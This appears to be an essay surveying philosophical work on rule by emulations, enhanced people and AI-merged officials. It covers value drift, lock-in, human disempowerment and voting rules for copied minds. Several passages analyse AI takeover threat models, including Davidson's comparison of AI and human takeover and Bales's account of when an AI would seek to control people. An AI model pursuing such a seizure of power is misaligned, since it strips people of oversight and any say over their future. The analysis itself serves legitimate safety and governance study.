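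He is more hopeful about beings that arose as we did. He thinks a civilisation that evolved under similar conditions would probably be a good successor, and doubts that details such as a planet 10% smaller would matter much. Emulations and enhanced people start out much closer to us than such a civilisation would. But he infers a civilisation's values from its origin, and that inference becomes less reliable with every change an emulated ruler goes through afterwards. He also strongly prefers an aligned AI to any good successor, because it would give people more time to think before doing anything irreversible.

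In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson goes further and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human takeover. He argues that evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors whenever these helped them survive and reproduce, and that everyday life still rewards subtler forms of both. Developers, by contrast, can reward AI systems for kindness and watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. He found the AI models of the time more patient, honest and selfless than people.

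But the ruler in question has seized power, so it isn't a typical AI or person, and Davidson thinks this changes both sides of the comparison. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose human values have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI values have a better average of 1, but a standard deviation of 3 because we know much less about them. Any human or AI that scores below −1 seizes power.

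| | Average score of all | Average score of those who seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Human beings | 0 | −1.5 |
| AI systems | 1 | −2.8 |

The AI systems are better on average, but the ones that take over are worse. Davidson doesn't accept that result as it stands, because he thinks a willingness to seize power depends more on disrespect for law and cooperation than on bad long-term goals. An AI that seizes power might have learned decent goals but not restraint. A person who takes over the world is likely to be high in the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, ruthless scheming and lack of empathy. Such a person might act out of sadism or revenge, which Davidson expects less of AI. He grants that much of this nastiness is a means to power, so a secure, rich dictator might behave better.

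His optimism about AI depends on how developers train it. He expects future systems to spend far more of their training on automated tasks, which reward making steady progress and never doing anything unnecessary. He thinks an AI with mostly those drives might waste large parts of the future but would probably still create a lot that people value.

A reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied on LessWrong that he and others had already weighed the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Neither side has measurements to settle it. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that the answer also depends on one's ethics. For a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever exist, the value of making AI share human preferences is very uncertain and might be close to zero. The value for people alive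 now is much clearer, because an AI that shares their preferences would probably keep them alive and improve their lives.

Davidson's warning about tyrants fits an upload who took over by force, but it has little to do with the enhanced politicians, who won elections and so were not selected for a readiness to seize power. Applied to the merged cabinet, his argument implies that if the AI component is kinder than the average minister, being persuaded by it might improve the government, and the ministers' values would get better by becoming less their own.

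### Asking a preserved mind

If values drift because each generation takes them from the one before, a ruler could try returning to the original values each time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) describe how in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a given human, and argue that it would make lock-in possible, meaning that a set of values or institutions could hold power for millions or perhaps trillions of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

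Writing, they observe, preserves too little. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think of a technology invented last year, but one could ask an emulation of a person. Their procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The institution stores the emulated mind in many places, with error correction so that the copies don't decay.
2. When a new or very important question comes up, it starts a fresh copy, which has had no chance to drift.
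3. It tells the copy only what is needed to judge the case. To reduce the influence of any one briefing, it starts several copies, briefs them differently and lets some advise on how to brief the others.
4. The copies discuss the question and decide.
5. The AI systems that do everyday work try to follow whatever this process would recommend, and the institution often resets them to a tested state.

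Storing data accurately is easy. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. Preserving judgement is harder. Finnveden and colleagues note that humans seem to store their values as many heuristics and habits of thought, mixed with everything else they know, so learning new facts may change those values.

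Three thousand subjective years after the scan, the founder's government might ask a copy of her about the rights of minds that didn't exist in her lifetime. A copy who spends an hour on the question won't understand it. A copy who studies it for ten years might, but she will then have lived through ten years that the original never had, in a world that would have astonished the original. Whoever writes the briefing could also steer her answer, as an adviser could. Using several briefings helps, because disagreement between the copies would show that the wording mattered, though not which copy to believe.

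The scheme might suit the merged cabinet better. If each minister had left an emulation of himself from the day before his operation, the emulations could review the treaty without the component's help. The component could then influence the review only through the file it sent. Nobody can make such emulations yet, but a panel of colleagues without implants could do a cruder version of the review.

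Finnveden and colleagues expect hard cases, in which well-informed copies endorse something that less-informed copies strongly reject, or copies with different experiences can't agree. They say a cautious institution could refuse to expose its minds to material that causes such disagreements. At the extreme, it would forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would stop progress in philosophy. It might even stop developing technology so that no new situations arose. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

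They also give reasons to doubt that long life alone would do this. Caplan attributes most of the ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China to succession, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they cited it, indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. A ruler who never died would still need guards who never changed their minds, and AI systems or resettable copies could fill that role.

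### What freezing would cost

Whether freezing values is a loss depends on what kind of continuity one wants. If continuity means that human values stay fixed, a government with frozen values succeeds completely. A merchant in 1800 who could have left behind a copy of his mind with a veto over who could vote would have considered that a success.

Someone who hopes that people's values will eventually converge should see freezing values as a disaster, because it stops people before they get there. Finnveden and colleagues allow that all institutions that take philosophy seriously might eventually converge on similar behaviour. Only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could then keep any values they liked, and Finnveden and colleagues hope that few would refuse. If values would not converge, freezing them does less harm, but it still rules out every change that people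 would have endorsed.

Enforcing values too firmly can also undermine them. In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith considers the worry that aligning AI would give some people too much control over the values that guide the future. He reminds readers that their own values include pluralism, tolerance and openness to values unlike theirs. A ruler who enforced tolerant people's opinions so firmly that nobody could ever dissent would be giving up their tolerance to preserve their other values.

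Complete openness is also risky, since the next group to gain power might lock in something much worse. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to prevent that, and that it might be good for a few things, such as basic human rights, to last for a very long time. They find it plausibly good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people have endorsed, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would fit the requirement of endorsed change fairly well, because it would protect people from drift that nobody chose while letting them change their minds.

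Such an institution would need a rule about whose votes and whose reflection count. In the founder's world, if each mind had one vote, her copies would control every amendment as soon as they outnumbered everyone else, which could happen in an afternoon.

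## Authority over people who stay unmodified

The founder's copies could control every amendment because giving each mind one vote works only if people can't copy themselves. Even if the copies used their majority well and governed by values that nearly everybody shared, the people they outvoted could still complain that they no longer had any say. That complaint is decisive under the authority criterion, which defines human control as control that is accountable to humanity as a whole, including the people who decline to be emulated, enhanced or merged.

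Rulers answer to people who can withhold something the rulers need, such as office, money or obedience. Enhanced politicians would meet the criterion if unmodified voters could remove them, while an unmodified dictator would fail it. It isn't enough for the ruled to be content, because people may be content with a ruler they could not refuse.

This standard is demanding, since no present government answers to all of humanity and many answer to only a few of their own citizens. A fairer test is whether unmodified people would have less say under altered rulers than ordinary people have now.

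### Three kinds of lost power

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that people could suffer if AI systems took power:

- Domination: somebody holds illegitimate power over them, where power over a person is the ability to make her do what she otherwise wouldn't.
- Incapacitation: they lose the ability to build good lives, with food, shelter, friendships and worthwhile things to do.
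- Disenfranchisement: humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales sets aside cases in which a group of humans seizes power, but his terms fit altered rulers well. To show that power over others isn't always domination, he borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their good. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. Some philosophers think that merely having such power is domination. On their view, a kind founder who commands every army dominates everyone, even if she never gives them an order.

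The enhanced politicians don't dominate anyone as long as voters can dismiss them. But voters who can't follow the arguments have to rely on the politicians' own explanations. Bales notes that shaping people's beliefs and preferences is also a way of exercising power. If the politicians became persuasive enough to win any election, the vote would no longer restrain them.

Bales thinks the risk of incapacitation depends heavily on how far an AI system's goals extend. A system whose goals cover vast stretches of space and time always has a use for more resources, and might leave people too little to live on. Emulations with much more modest goals could cause the same shortage if there were enough of them. In a footnote, Bales compares large numbers of systems that each take a little to a plague of locusts. A billion copies who each wanted only one computer would compete with unmodified people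 for land and electricity. An enhanced minority would be less of a threat in this respect, because it would be small and its members would need roughly what other people need.

Whether humanity is disenfranchised, in Bales's sense, depends on who counts as human. Humanity keeps its influence even if one human dictator makes every decision. So if the founder's copies are human, humanity has not lost control, although no unmodified person has any. Carlsmith's early definition of AI takeover has the same problem. The authority criterion avoids it because it concerns the people who stayed unmodified.

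Unmodified people could therefore lose as much under emulations as under AI systems, and the loss might last longer under an enhanced minority. Bales argues that an AI system has a reason to control people only in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to overpower them but still needs their labour or fears their resistance. A much stronger system might ignore them. Emulations might pass through that zone quickly because of their speed and numbers. Enhanced people would need nurses, builders and soldiers until machines could replace those workers, so they might have a reason to control everyone else for generations. They would also have a reason to bargain because, as Bales points out, getting other people's labour through trade often takes fewer resources than getting it by force.

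### Ruled by relatives

None of these losses depends on whether the ruler is a relative. A king who imprisons his cousin still takes away the cousin's freedom. If kinship matters, it is because it changes how rulers are likely to behave. According to Bales, one safeguard against extinction is that many decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues. An emulation who remembers her children would probably care too, at least at first. That is an advantage over an AI with alien goals, though selection and long subjective lives could erode it, and Davidson's doubts about people who seize power also apply to the founder.

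Kinship could also make a takeover easier. Most people would be alarmed if an unfamiliar AI system asked for command of the army. A popular founder who had created half the country's jobs might be given it if she asked, because people would think of her as one of their own.

### For and against handing over

In Hanson's forecast, unmodified people live on their investments. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review of his book in Scientific American, calls this too optimistic. It argues that the income would go only to people who owned something at the start, and that uploads clever enough to run the economy should find a way to take it from them. Unless the uploads granted some welfare, unmodified people would die out.

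In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman share Caplan's worry that upheavals in digital time would come too often for people to survive them all. They conclude that unmodified people would need an extremely stable peace and firm protection of their property. Hanson's retirees would depend on both but could not enforce either.

The Scientific American reviewer also questions Hanson's view that uploads, being smarter and more rational, would be a worthy replacement for us. Uploads might not be conscious, and if they lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could kill them all. The reviewer thinks these doubts are reason enough not to upload until we know more, and considers holding back some of the underlying research, though it has many other uses.

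Others think that a world mostly populated by digital successors could be very good. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, an earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than people can, because they could live on few resources, think fast and perhaps feel much greater pleasure. Anyone who values the creation of good new lives has a reason to want many of them. A simple utilitarian would have to go further and hand over everything to such minds once they existed, even if humanity perished. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend that, and they cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who treats the prospect as a reason not to create such beings.

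Bostrom and Shulman propose a compromise in which digital minds would receive 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary people might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because the total would be so much larger than today's wealth. In their later list, they suggest other minimums, in decreasing order of confidence: every person should have a fantastically good life, every person should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and present humanity together should control perhaps 10% of all natural resources and wealth. For eight billion people, the quadrillionths would total only 0.0008% of the accessible universe, less than a tenth of the human share in the compromise.

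The compromise prevents incapacitation but not disenfranchisement. Unmodified people would be extremely rich but have almost no influence over the long-run future, and they would have to trust the other side to keep its word. Shulman and Bostrom recognise this difficulty and suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. This might work, but humans would then live well only because others continued to want them to. Philosophers who object to the mere possession of power over others call this domination.

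In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) opposes handing the future to AI. He argues that autonomous, general AI that surpasses people would be a second species and then replace ours, and that the future would belong to it even if it treated us well. He wants governments to limit the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI systems, to hold developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, and to encourage powerful tools that people can control.

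Aguirre writes about AI rather than uploading, but a fast emulation that could do any job would have the combination he fears of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. His language about species applies less well to uploads, since a change of species need not matter much in itself. His argument about who should decide is stronger. He allows that we may eventually choose to build more sovereign systems, but says humanity as a whole should take that decision deliberately, "not by default in a race between tech companies and nations". Somebody who welcomes digital successors could agree that the decision should be made this way.

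Bales adds that once AI systems with moral status exist and outnumber us, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, but it doesn't follow that we should want this while we are still deciding whether to create them. If he is right, unmodified people have their best claim to a say before large numbers of digital minds are running.

### Consent to being changed

Agreeing to be changed is different from agreeing to be governed by people who have changed, and the first kind of consent can spread without the second. A world government that let everyone choose freely whether to upload could therefore still lack the consent it needs.

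In a hypothetical parliament of 100 members, one member wants an AI implant and gets one. A second would prefer that nobody had them, but is unwilling to compete with an enhanced colleague without one, so she gets one too. A third holds out until two colleagues have implants, a fourth until three do, and so on. All 100 members end up merged with AI, and all of them consented. Yet 99 of them preferred a parliament without implants, and they would have voted 99 to one to ban implants at the start.

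Whether the hundredth member chose the implant freely depends partly on what refusing would have left her with. Nobody threatened her, and her colleagues did her no obvious wrong by becoming cleverer. But if refusing would have meant losing her seat, her income and any hope of being heard, her signature shows only that she thought refusing was worse. Universal literacy also reduced the influence of people who never learned to read, and few of us think it was coercion. However, those people could still vote, and people who learned to read stayed in charge of their own minds, whereas an implant's supplier may be able to change it later.

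Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard, even for minds as capable as a human adult. People may fail to foresee the drawbacks of a change to their minds, then not want to reverse it because their new motives favor keeping it. Employers, religious leaders, political movements, friends and relatives may press them to adopt extreme loyalties, and governments may force them to. An emulation's maker may also engineer a mind that agrees to anything, or find one unusually compliant person and make enough copies to form an enormous underclass.

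They suggest stricter standards for consent, bans on some changes, and limits on people's exposure to extremely persuasive AI. An emulation could also let an earlier saved state of itself approve or veto a change after seeing the results. A person with an implant can't do that, but she could have a trial period, after which a panel she had named beforehand would decide whether the implant stayed.

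None of this would stop the race in the parliament, where every member understood the choice. Stopping it would take a collective rule, such as a ban on implants or a guarantee that members without them would keep equal speaking time, staff and access to information. The guarantee is less restrictive than a ban because the one enthusiast could still have his implant, and it would make refusing much easier for the others.

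### Whether emulations should have political rights

If emulations are people, a government that answered only to unmodified people would not answer to all of humanity. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation, Emma, and count disenfranchisement among the wrongs she might suffer. She has much the same interests as an ordinary adult and must obey the same laws, but she can't vote, own property or sign contracts. Her makers also don't let her form political opinions, in case these annoy customers.

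Bostrom and Shulman give the principle behind the complaint, which is that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They also hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. The founder's emulation would then have the same moral status as the founder.

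Special treatment for unmodified people is hard to defend. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether a community may favour its own members, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. But emulations who worked as administrators or assistants would belong to the community, and people might have closer ties to them than to distant strangers. Emulations are also built much as we are, so differences in how digital minds are built couldn't justify treating them worse.

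Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) would extend political standing further still. In *Artificial Persons*, they start from the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is anyone who has a sense of justice and can form and pursue a view of what is good in life. They argue that neither capacity requires consciousness. If they are right, the founder's emulation could be a citizen even if it felt nothing, and a court could decide the matter without first settling which theory of consciousness is correct. They don't think present AI systems have both capacities, and they expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately.

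According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny legal personhood to AI systems in advance. In 2026, many political and civil organisations endorsed a declaration that developers should not design AI systems that would deserve personhood. If a law denying AI systems personhood defined AI broadly enough to include emulations, a citizen could lose her vote by uploading.

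Which rights emulations get also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for rights that protect digital people from interference, such as owning property, making contracts and suing those who harm them, but warns that some rights could ease a takeover by giving digital people more legitimate power. The right to vote could do this in a single day, while property and contract rights could do it slowly by making digital people rich.

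### A million voters and 1.1 million copies

Suppose a country has a million voters, and one of them makes 1.1 million copies of herself. If every copy has a vote, she and her copies cast 1,100,001 of the 2,100,000 votes, or 52.4%, and win whenever they agree. She could guarantee a majority with 999,999 copies, but would usually need far fewer to win, because other people disagree with one another. If the others split 51 to 49, about 20,000 copies voting with the losing side would reverse the result.

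The copies would also be cheap because, as Kent points out, a company needs only one brain scan to make a million emulations of the same person, but a million scans to emulate a million different people. A mind that could merge as well as divide would not have to support its copies afterwards. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes such a "fission-fusion monster", which could divide to elect its favourite candidate and collect extra welfare payments. Even without an election, the founder's copies would reduce the welfare paid to each person. A budget that paid a million people 20,000 each would pay about 9,500 each after the copies had claimed their share.

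Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either change the "one person, one vote" rule or regulate the production of such minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find a deeper problem with the rule, which is that it assumes persons are easy to count. The table compares five rules, assuming the founder is still alive and unmodified.

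| Rule | Votes for the founder and her copies | Can they pass a law alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 1,100,001 (52.4%) | Yes |
| One vote, divided among all copies | 1 (0.0001%) | No |
| At most 1,000 votes per original person | 1,000 (0.1%) | No |
| One vote per copy after a waiting period | 1 at first, then 1,100,001 | Yes, after the wait |
| One vote per copy, but laws also need a majority of unmodified voters | 1,100,001 (52.4%), of which 1 is an unmodified vote | No |

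The rule of division comes from a commenter in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among emulations. Whenever someone makes a copy, the two share the original vote, so the total number of votes never grows and politics shifts only when somebody changes their mind. The rule works well on the day of copying, but copies can become as different as the ones in the port and the treasury, and each would still have less than a millionth of a vote. The commenter would also apply the rule to biological children, so a mother would lose part of her vote with each birth.

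A cap lets large lineages have some extra weight but invites alliances. If $N$ people each start with one vote and each lineage may have up to $c$ votes, then $k$ allied lineages have a majority when

$$k > \frac{N}{c + 1}$$

With a million people and a cap of 1,000 votes per lineage, a thousand lineages would be enough for a majority. Hanson's thousand clans could therefore take over the government as well as the economy. A cap of ten would raise the number needed to more than 90,000, but it would also leave almost every emulation with a tiny fraction of a vote.

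Waiting periods treat copies like children, who can't vote until they turn 18. The law would have to count either calendar years or the years a copy experiences. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience 18 years in under a week, but 18,000 years if it had to wait 18 calendar years. The delay is meant to let copies become different from one another, so a government might instead test whether they had. Commenters object that a lineage could easily fake the differences, and that a state that decides how children must differ politically from their parents might as well write the policies itself.

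The alternative is to license copying and keep one vote per mind. Commenters expect this to produce either an illegal underworld of copies or a huge class of copies without rights. One suggests that anyone who makes an illegal copy should forfeit their legal rights and property to the copy, which might deter a rich founder but not someone with nothing to lose. Bostrom and Shulman accept that illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power than otherwise similar minds, to remove the incentive to make them. This would penalise the copies for an offence they didn't commit, and inspectors would need access to private computers to find them.

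Another commenter would replace elections with a composite ruler made from every citizen's memories. These might be memories of poverty or of losing a child. The ruler's makers would remove duplicates, so people would gain little influence by making a million copies of themselves. But whoever merged the memories would have the sort of power over the ruler that OpenMind had over Emma.

Separate majorities fit the authority criterion best, because no law could pass without the consent of the people who had declined to change. But half a million unmodified voters could permanently block laws that a billion emulations wanted, and the emulations could reasonably call this rule by a hereditary minority. The veto might therefore cover only matters that directly affect unmodified people, such as their property, their safety and the protection of the veto itself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether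 humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or live as two peoples with something like international law between them. Separation would end the dispute over votes, but a vastly stronger neighbour could still dominate a small country that had its own parliament.

These rules also need someone to enforce them. If the founder's copies make up the police and the army, a veto lasts only as long as they respect it. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups to jointly supervise and control any autonomous security forces. By the same reasoning, a court would need officers who were not the founder's copies, and unmodified people would need a share in the command, so that no one else could order the forces to ignore their veto.
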